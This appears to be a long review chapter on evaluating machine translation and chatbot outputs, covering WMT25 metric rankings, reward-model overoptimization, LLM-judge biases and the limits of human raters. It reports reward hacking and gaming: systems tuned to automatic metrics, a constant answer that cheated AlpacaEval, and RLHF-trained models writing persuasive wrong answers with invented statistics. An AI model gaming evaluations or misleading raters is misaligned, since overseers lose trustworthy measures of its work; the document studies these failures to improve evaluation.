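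A translation system can also fail by copying the source. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, tested whether CometKiwi-XL gives such copies high scores. The metric compares an output with the source without taking the required language into account, so it might score an exact copy as a perfect translation. The team replaced the opening of each human reference with the matching share of the source text. In a separate test, they deleted the opening.

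| Share of the reference's opening affected | Replaced with source text | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.23 | not tested |

Copying lowered CometKiwi-XL's score about as much as leaving the text out, so the metric passed this test. In real outputs, the link between copying and metric scores was also weak. The strongest positive correlation was 0.061, for XCOMET-XL.

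A full copy of an English paragraph is an easy error to detect, however. Some systems wrote Hindi when the task required Marathi, or Modern Standard Arabic when it required Egyptian Arabic, and Kocmi and colleagues expect metrics of this type to miss these errors. MetricX-25's developers now include the language in the metric's input and, when the dialect matters, the country.

The same study found that the five metrics in WMT's automatic ranking often disagreed about individual paragraphs. For each paragraph and metric, the organisers sorted the systems' translations into ten groups by score. In about 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart. At least one of the two must have been badly wrong each time, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

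### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT in 2025

The clearest recent case of optimising for metrics comes from WMT's main translation contest. Before the human evaluation, the organisers combined three trained metrics (XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL) and two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A) into an automatic ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter translation model from Tencent, came first in this ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri.

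Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) reported first place in 30 of 31 language pairs, based on the automatic ranking. Human raters covered only 16 pairs, and they rated Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall. In the human evaluation, Shy-hunyuan-MT was statistically level with the best machine system only in English to Korean and English to Italian. The table compares it with the highest-scoring other machine system in seven pairs where it ranked first automatically. The ranks include the human translation where there was one, and a range means that the tests could not separate the systems within it.

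| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best other system, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

The organisers describe its human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems, but the gap varied widely between language pairs. In eight of the 14 pairs where raters used ESA, it finished within 3.5 points of the best system. It was also the best of the small, openly available systems in 10 pairs. The automatic ranking correctly showed that the system was strong for its size, but overrated it by placing it first in nearly every language.

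### Training on a metric and selecting by it

A developer can optimise for a metric by training a system to produce high-scoring text, or by generating several candidates and choosing between them with the metric. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that they trained on metrics. Their reward for a translation was

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

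where DeepSeek is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. XCOMET was also part of WMT's automatic ranking, though WMT used a smaller version than the one named in Tencent's technical report. That report adds that the DeepSeek prompts came from GEMBA, the same family of prompts that WMT used for its two LLM judges. The system therefore trained on close relatives of three of the five metrics that later ranked it.

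The training method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model translate the same source several times. It then compares each translation's reward, rᵢ, with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes translations with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If three translations have rewards of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, their values of A are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 give the same values, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. When translations are almost equally good, the small differences between their rewards may be mostly metric error, but the model learns from them as strongly as from large ones. Over many steps, it can pick up whatever habits the metric overrates.

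Tencent's team saw some of these problems during development. Late in training, its models tended to produce repetitive text, so the team added a penalty for repetition. It also added a reward for correct terminology because XCOMET might not capture terminology well.

Zheng and colleagues also trained another model to combine candidate translations. The translation model produced five versions of each text under different settings, and the combining model, trained on the same reward, could either select the highest-scoring version or write a new translation from all five. The paper doesn't say which option produced the submission, so we know that the team trained on metrics but not whether it also re-ranked finished translations.

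Other teams certainly did re-rank. Shiroma (2025), in *SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*, used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate that is most similar to the other candidates according to a metric. With n candidates and a metric M, it picks the candidate y with the highest value of

(1/n) × Σ M(y, yⱼ)

where each candidate yⱼ in turn serves as a stand-in for a reference. Shiroma used COMET-22 as one of the metrics. If COMET-22 overrates a certain kind of wording, this method will tend to select it, and an evaluation with COMET-22 will then reward it again.

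Selecting outputs by a metric inflates their scores even when the metric is fairly good. Suppose a candidate's metric score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of five candidates, its metric score will on average be 1.64 points above that of a typical candidate, but its quality will be only 0.82 points higher. With 100 candidates, the gains are 3.55 and 1.77. Selection improves quality in this example, but the metric score rises by twice as much. A rival system that did not select by the metric does not have its score inflated this way, so it can rank lower despite being better.

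### How much of the gap optimisation explains

The organisers say only that training on metrics "may" explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop. To examine this further, the table below gives individual metric scores for English to Czech from the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Higher is better in every column. Laniqo, another small system in the table, used minimum Bayes risk decoding and reference-free metrics after generating its translations.

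| System | Human raters | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge | XCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 0.574 | 0.633 | −6.2 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 0.639 | 0.658 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 0.576 | 0.630 | −6.6 |
| Laniqo | 66.1 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 0.608 | 0.643 | −6.5 |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini, while both LLM judges put Gemini slightly ahead, as the raters did. The disagreement is even clearer for Laniqo. XCOMET-XL ranked it second of all the systems in this language pair, but raters and GPT-4.1 both scored it more than 20 points below Gemini. This would be expected if Laniqo selected its translations with a metric closely related to XCOMET.

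Shy-hunyuan-MT also led on MetricX, which was not part of its reward. Its higher scores may partly reflect real quality, since raters preferred it to GPT-4.1. But the organisers warn that trained metrics' scores tend to correlate strongly, so a system trained on one may gain on the others. This would help explain why COMET-22's scores had agreed better with raters' once Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned in this way.

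Optimisation is a weaker explanation for the largest gap between metric and human scores, which was in Egyptian Arabic. XCOMET-XL gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and GPT-4.1 0.265, while raters gave them 3.2 and 77.0. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic in this task, and raters also gave scores below 5 to several systems that Tencent had no part in, including 1.7 to ONLINE-B, a commercial translation service that the organisers added. The most likely cause is that the metrics did not detect the wrong variety of Arabic, which would have inflated a system's score whether or not its developers had optimised for those metrics.

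The two languages with the least training data don't fit the explanation neatly either. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. In Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked well down the list on chrF++, and raters placed it last of the systems they scored, with 1.7 out of 100. Zheng and colleagues list a chrF++ score of 40.6 for their system in Bhojpuri, but the organisers list 28.8 and give 40.6 as Gemini's score. In Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on chrF++, even though the ranking used no neural metrics. Raters scored even the human translation below 10 in Maasai, so their ranking of the systems may mean little.

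Optimising for a metric can produce a system that human raters score highly. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Algharb, an Alibaba system that combined word alignment with minimum Bayes risk decoding. In English to Chinese, raters put it first with 88.4, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT with 88.2, whereas the automatic ranking placed Shy-hunyuan-MT above Algharb, with a larger gap between them. A developer can therefore improve quality by selecting translations with a metric, but needs human raters or an independent metric to measure the improvement.

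The inflated scores also affect other teams. WMT's raters score only about 18 systems per language pair, most of them chosen by the automatic ranking. A system that is not chosen keeps its automatic rank as its official result. A team that declined to optimise for metrics could therefore lose its place in the human evaluation to one that did, and no human score would correct its rank.

### When more optimisation lowers quality

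In the example with normally distributed errors, quality keeps rising as the developer generates more candidates. Real metrics can behave worse, because some texts receive very high scores for bad reasons and a wider search is more likely to find them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in reward models, which are trained metrics for chatbot answers.

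They treated the scores of a large reward model, the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled which of two answers was better, and the team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold score changed. One method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the team keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

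To compare different amounts of optimisation, the team measured how far the selected answers had moved from the model's ordinary ones. The measure is called Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and for best-of-n selection it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

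Here α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. Both depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. As an invented example, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Number of answers, n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose 10,000 answers and get worse results than with 147. In this example, five answers are enough for 70% of the maximum gain.

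Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that GRPO performs, produced a similar rise and fall but with a different formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Larger proxies and more training data generally allowed a higher gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but this did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early. Zheng and colleagues later used the same kind of penalty with Shy-hunyuan-MT.

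The main limitation is that the "true" score came from another model. This made it practical to score thousands of answers, but nobody checked whether people would have liked the answers at the supposed peak. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels and may have shared some of its flaws. The design also left out the inconsistencies found in human labels. The experiment gives good evidence that optimising for an imperfect copy of a metric can eventually lower the score on the original metric, but a translation team could not use it to predict when human readers would start to notice a decline.

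### Biases in LLM judges

Researchers can test LLM judges for weaknesses in the same way, by changing something irrelevant to quality. The 2023 MT-Bench study tested three weaknesses, including sensitivity to the order of the answers. Each judge saw two similar answers to a question, then the same answers in reverse order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Both answers came from the same model, so they were unusually close in quality. Order should matter less when one answer is clearly better.

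To test for length bias, the team took 23 answers that contained lists and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then inserted the reworded list before the original, making the answer longer and more repetitive. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. All three models are now obsolete, but the results show that judges do not always share the same biases.

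Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge's own answers may deserve their high scores. The MT-Bench team found that, compared with human votes, GPT-4 as judge gave itself a win rate about 10% higher, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. The team considered the data too limited to establish a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested self-preference more directly by training models to recognise their own summaries. Models that became better at this also favoured their own summaries more. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, although the training could have changed the models in other ways.

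WMT's Czech scores allow a small check for self-preference in more recent judges. GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 7.2 points above Command A's. Command A also scored GPT-4.1's translations above its own, by 6.0 points. If each judge favours itself, the effect here is only about a point. Both judges gave GPT-4.1 a larger lead than the human raters' 4.4 points, but self-preference cannot explain why Command A did so.

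### Correcting the biases

Position bias is the easiest to correct. The evaluator runs each comparison in both orders and either averages the results or declares a tie when the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judgements and can turn many close comparisons into ties, but it stops a system from winning because of where its answer appeared. Telling the judge to ignore the order, as some prompts do, doesn't guarantee that.

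Correcting for length takes more work, because a longer answer can also be more helpful. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from which chatbot wrote the answer, how its length differs from the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the chatbot's answers if both models' answers had been equally long.

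The team tested the correction by asking the same chatbot to be more concise or more verbose. Its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, so an instruction about length could turn a clear loss into a clear win. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although Arena voters can be swayed by style too. The correction removed most, but not all, of the advantage from verbosity, and it did not adjust for other features that a judge might overrate.

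*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that AlpacaEval 2.0 could still be gamed. The team submitted a program that gave the same answer to every instruction, and it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, higher than any genuine chatbot on the leaderboard at the time. Because they had designed the answer to exploit the judge, the result is weak evidence of how well AlpacaEval ranks ordinary chatbots. But a person reading even a few of the winning answers would have noticed the problem at once, which is a strong reason for the organisers of an open leaderboard to read some of the outputs before publishing a result.

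## Experiments on the human raters themselves

Most errors in machine-written text are harder to see than AlpacaEval's constant answer, so several teams have tested whether raters notice them. Some gave raters texts whose author or correctness the researchers already knew. Others gave the same texts to raters and to people with more expertise or context, then compared the two groups' verdicts.

### Telling machine text from human text

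In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether a person or a model had written short English stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words. The machine passages came from GPT-2 or from its much larger successor, GPT-3. Workers identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

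The team also looked at the workers' reasons, because this result could simply mean that GPT-3 wrote well. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only 25% concerned content. Form was the wrong thing to judge by, because GPT-3 was already fluent and its mistakes were more often factual errors or inconsistencies. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with spelling mistakes convincing some that the author was human and others that it was a machine. They agreed with each other about as often as chance would produce, yet they chose "definitely" for about half of their verdicts, roughly as often as with GPT-2.

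The team then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. Instructions about what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, three practice texts with explained answers raised it to 55%, and three side-by-side comparisons raised it to 53%. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and their effect was not significant within any single kind of text. They did shift workers' attention towards content, which now accounted for half of the points in their explanations. A fourth exercise, which asked workers to rewrite the text to make it more human, failed because fewer than 30% of them stayed with it.

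Longer training or raters from a different profession may help more. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which trained raters recognised GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time, though the texts and set-up were different. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a 2021 study by Karpinska and colleagues, in which the expert raters were English teachers, as evidence that telling human from machine text by then required experts. Models have improved a lot since, so untrained readers are unlikely to do better today.

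However, a reader may recognise a chatbot's style immediately and still find the answer excellent. These experiments are better evidence of what hurried raters notice than of the quality of the texts. Clark and colleagues recommend giving raters a reason to care about the content, for example by having them use the text for something.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues announced that their Chinese–English system matched professional translators on news. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and their scores for the system and for the professionals did not differ significantly, which was the team's definition of human parity. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, because a test that is too small or too insensitive will also fail to find one.

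In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk compared the same human and machine translations using a different test. Professional translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience saw both versions of either a single sentence or a whole article and picked the better one. Four of them saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning more accurately. Another four saw only the two versions and judged which was better English. The table leaves out ties.

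| Question | Text shown | Preferred the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Which is more accurate? | Whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The first result is not statistically significant, but the other three are. Professionals who judged the accuracy of single sentences therefore did no better than the crowd workers at separating the human from the machine. Whole articles exposed mistakes that could not be seen in single sentences. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader who sees only one of those sentences cannot detect that the name changes,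 and neither could the system, because it translated each sentence separately.

The study was small, the raters often disagreed with each other, and 58% is not a large majority. Context also can't explain why translators who saw only the English preferred the human version even for single sentences. Läubli and colleagues suggest that the raters who read the source, most of them native speakers of Chinese, were more tolerant of the machine's literal wording. Still, the study undermined the parity claim, because a modest change to the test reversed the result.

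*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also considered the choice of raters and how translators had produced the references. It noted that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers were done when translation systems were weaker. Crowd workers who reliably spot garbled sentences may miss errors of meaning in fluent ones.

### Professional translators and the crowd

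Freitag and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, using translations from WMT's 2020 contest. For each of two language pairs, they chose ten translations of the same test set, two or three of them by people. Six professional translators marked errors using MQM, and a separate group of six scored the translations on the 0-to-6 scale, as did crowd workers. All the raters could see the surrounding document. The table shows how selected translations ranked under each method and in WMT's original ranking.

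| Translation | WMT's raters | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German: OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese–English: human A | not scored | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English: human B | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
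| Chinese–English: DiDi (machine) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese–English: THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT's raters had placed one professional translation from Chinese below every machine translation they scored, but both groups of professionals placed it above them all. The two groups shared no members and used different methods, yet their rankings nearly matched, which suggests that the choice of raters mattered more than the choice between a simple scale and error marking. MQM separated human translations from machine translations by a wider margin, though.

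WMT's original ranking is not a clean example of crowd work, though. Its English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and it had fewer than one usable rating for every two segments. For Chinese–English, crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference and never read the source. It is fairer to compare the crowd with the professionals who used the same 0-to-6 scale. In English–German, the crowd workers apparently found nearly everything good. Their average scores for the ten translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

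The paraphrase in the table is an existing human translation that linguists reworded as heavily as they could without changing its meaning. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source, and so mark down a freer version that professionals recognise as correct.

Together with the parity dispute, these results suggest that neither expertise nor context is enough alone. The professionals in 2018, who saw single sentences, could not separate human from machine translations on accuracy. The crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues' study saw the document and still ranked a machine first in Chinese–English.

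Freitag and colleagues used professional translators' error marks as their standard, so their study can't rule out that professionals prefer the work of other professionals. But the English–German results are evidence against this explanation. Machine translations were penalised 4.3 times as heavily as the two ordinary human translations for mistranslation, but only twice as heavily for awkward style. If the preference were mainly a matter of professional taste, the gap should have been larger for style.

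### Confident wording

Raters can also be wrong in the same direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error while other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so tuning a chatbot to such scores rewards always answering more than being right.

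In a second experiment, the team secretly instructed the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The figures exclude refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
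| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles by accuracy in exactly the opposite order from the researchers, rating the most confident answers as the most accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers and could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Neither problem is large enough to explain why the crowd found errors in one in 45 authoritative answers when the researchers found them in one in four.

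The working conditions probably explain part of it. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking two answers. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes for both.

General impressions also influenced the error marks. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for Colombo and colleagues' results.

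### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the chatbot learns to score highly on a reward model trained on people's judgements. If raters reward confident mistakes, the chatbot may learn to make its mistakes more confidently.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they could check correctness without the raters. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The team recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and gave them three minutes per answer. For the second, they recruited 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their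 own tests. The team paid raters a bonus for correct verdicts. The table shows how often the raters approved a wrong answer.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

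Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models became barely more accurate. Laziness among the raters does not explain the rise, since they spent about as long on the answers as before, and the students wrote slightly more tests. Before training, models often argued for a wrong answer in ways that exposed the error, such as starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, their arguments were more consistent, and some supported a wrong answer with invented statistics. The trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote.

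The three-minute time limit makes the results for questions less surprising. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people could not read properly in that time, so raters had to depend on the model's argument. These conditions resemble how people often rate chatbots, but the results are weak evidence of how a careful reader with an hour would do. The programming experiment used no human feedback in training. Instead, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, because students in a pilot study had checked programs in roughly that way.

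In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast more serious doubt on the study. They reviewed its code and reported major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the three experimental settings, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not retest the other two, and they accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

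The bugs concern how the models learned to write misleading answers, not how often people approved those answers. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore still useful evidence that time-limited raters accept many persuasive mistakes, but it is now poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces more of them.

### Noise, shared bias and legitimate disagreement

More raters would solve some of these problems and leave others untouched. Suppose each rater's score is the text's true quality plus two errors. One is an individual error, with standard deviation σ, that differs randomly from rater to rater. The other is a shared error, b, that all the raters make. The typical error of the average of n raters is then

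√(b² + σ²/n)

The table uses invented values on a scale of 0 to 100, with σ = 15.

| Number of raters | Typical error with no shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

The average score from a hundred raters comes very close to the truth if they share no bias, but a shared bias of 5 points makes it converge on a score that is 5 points wrong. Crowd raters' preference for literal translations and their trust in confident answers are both shared biases. Training a metric on more scores from the same sort of people will only make the metric reproduce these biases more closely.

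Taking a majority vote can even increase errors. If each of three independent raters has a 46.7% chance of approving a wrong answer, the majority will approve it about 45% of the time. If the chance is 70.2%, as it was after training in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the majority will approve it about 79% of the time. This calculation unrealistically assumes that every wrong answer is equally convincing, but it shows why a vote helps only when raters are right more often than they are wrong.

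Agreement between raters does not reveal a shared bias, because two raters who both overlook an error still agree. Hosking and colleagues reported good agreement on factual errors in their first experiment, but their raters could have missed the same errors.

Differences in strictness between raters are easier to deal with. The strictest of Freitag and colleagues' six professionals gave Chinese–English translations an average penalty of 6.27, and the most lenient gave 3.50. This did little harm to the ranking because every rater scored all ten translations of the documents assigned to them, so a strict rater was strict with all ten. If each person had rated different systems, a system could have come first because it was assigned a lenient rater.

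Raters can also disagree without either having made a mistake. One reader may want a one-line answer about boiling an egg, while another may want the timings for soft and hard yolks. If half the readers give the short answer 90 and half give it 30, the average of 60 matches nobody's opinion, yet a metric that predicts 60 would get full marks. Forcing people to choose one label causes a similar problem. A rater who thinks a remark could fairly count as either rude or joking has to pick one, so the "correct" answer partly reflects how people break ties.

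Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied a task where such disagreement is common. They had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether the speaker expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or evaluated a thing. After a semester of training and practice, the students still did not reach high agreement. Language models agreed best with a trained linguist whose labels served as the standard. However, the students were not native speakers of English and did not meet to resolve their differences, and the linguist's labels may reflect only one of several defensible readings, so the result does not show that the models understood the talks better than the students did. In an older project that Imamovic and colleagues describe, two annotators disagreed about similar categories and could both give plausible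 reasons for their choices.

Researchers can sometimes tell the three problems apart. Asking the same person to rate a text again reveals random error, and checking the facts can reveal a shared bias. When raters still disagree after explaining their reasons and checking the facts, it makes sense to keep the full distribution of their answers, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend for questions of taste.

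Vague questions create further disagreement. If one team uses "fluency" to mean correct grammar and another uses it to mean natural style, their scores cannot be compared, even if every rater is careful. In their review, Dhar and colleagues list inconsistent criteria and reporting among the main problems of human evaluation. They cite Howcroft and colleagues' *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), which called for standardised definitions. They also found that missing documentation, data and code make human evaluations particularly hard to repeat. Even a result that has been repeated can be wrong, because a software bug can produce the same error both times.

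### When outputs match the raters' own work

In WMT's 2025 translation contest, human translations reached the winning group in only six of 15 language pairs, although researchers used to treat human writing as the upper limit of quality. The systems may have been better, the human translations may have been careless, or the raters may have overlooked the machines' mistakes, as WMT's raters did in 2020. The 2025 raters marked errors before giving a score, which should have made them more careful, but their scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

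A similar claim about chatbots depends on how the researchers asked raters to judge the texts. Hosking and colleagues report that human reference texts received the lowest overall scores of the five sources they compared, but this was true only among raters who had first checked the texts for errors, and the margin was 0.01 on a five-point scale. Among raters who scored only overall quality, the references came third. Looking for particular errors first had changed raters' overall judgement of the texts.

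Experts make mistakes even when a question has a definite answer. FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics written by experts, and in June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a revision that corrected errors in 42% of its problems. Such errors may cause a model to lose marks for correct answers. Mathematicians can check a disputed answer by working through the problem again, but there is no equivalent procedure for a disputed translation, so mistakes in human scores could stay hidden for much longer.

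### What better evaluation can repair

Human judgement can still be useful despite these failures. In most of the experiments, researchers discovered the raters' mistakes by asking other people who had more expertise, more time or more of the text. In Freitag and colleagues' study, professionals who read whole documents gave consistent rankings of translation systems, whether they used a simple scale or detailed error marking. An organiser who can afford only one improvement should therefore probably pay for better raters rather than a more elaborate form.

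Protocols still help. Requiring raters to highlight an error makes it harder for them to mark down a translation merely because it is unusual. Having the same people rate every system cancels out differences in strictness, and WMT's contrastive annotation goes further by showing the competing translations on one screen. Dhar and colleagues also mention pilot studies and registering the plan in advance, which would catch some mistakes before anyone spends the budget.

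Tools might also help raters catch persuasive mistakes that they would otherwise accept. Other researchers have tried having one model criticise another's answer, write test cases for it or argue against it in a debate. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work had not tested whether the tools help with subtle, misleading errors, where people most need help. The tools could also mislead raters, who may trust a confident criticism as readily as a confident answer.

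## Records of professional evaluation campaigns

Expert raters with plenty of time would avoid many of these mistakes, but they cost money. WMT's campaigns show how much work is involved, because the organisers publish the scores and report how long raters took.

### Effort and agreement in 2025

In 2025, professional annotators scored translations for WMT in 16 language pairs, using ESA for 14 and MQM for the other two. Kocmi and colleagues report that a segment took 23 seconds in the fastest language pair and 101 in the slowest. Segments averaged about 100 words, so a rater who read both the source and the translation in 23 seconds would have to read over 500 words a minute, roughly twice an ordinary pace, while also marking errors. Some language pairs had many translations in the wrong language, which a rater can reject at a glance. This can explain some of the fast scores, and skimming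 may explain others.

For the 14 ESA pairs, the published counts and times add up to about 106,000 annotations and 2,100 hours, or 71 seconds per annotation. These annotations covered only half of the test set. The size of the test set gives a rough check on their number. Twelve of the pairs had English sources with 384 segments each, and two had Czech sources with 452 each, for a total of 5,512 segments. If two raters scored each output from 18 systems on half of these segments, that would give about 99,000 scores, which is close to the reported number.

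The total in hours counts only the raters' timed work. It leaves out training, breaks, the two MQM pairs and the organisers' time. At a hypothetical rate of €30 an hour, the scoring would cost €63,000, and scoring the whole test set would cost twice as much.

Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across the language pairs. Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement, so an organiser can't assume that a slow campaign with many marked errors is reliable. A few very bad systems can inflate agreement between raters, just as they can inflate a metric's correlation.

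### Ways of reducing the work

WMT's 2025 raters saw only some of the systems. The organisers had chosen most of these by automatic score. Dropping a third of the systems saves about a third of the rating work, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that the automatic scores may favour systems that use metrics to choose between candidate translations.

The organisers also saved effort by concentrating on source texts that the systems had translated differently, since scoring near-identical translations does little to show which system is best. But the selected texts are unrepresentative. Suppose two systems both score 90 on 90 out of 100 segments, and on the other ten one scores 90 and the other 70. Their averages differ by 2 points. A campaign that scores only those ten segments will rank the systems correctly but report a difference of 20 points. Raters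 may also miss mistakes that all the systems share, such as translating an idiom literally, because segments with similar translations are less likely to be selected.

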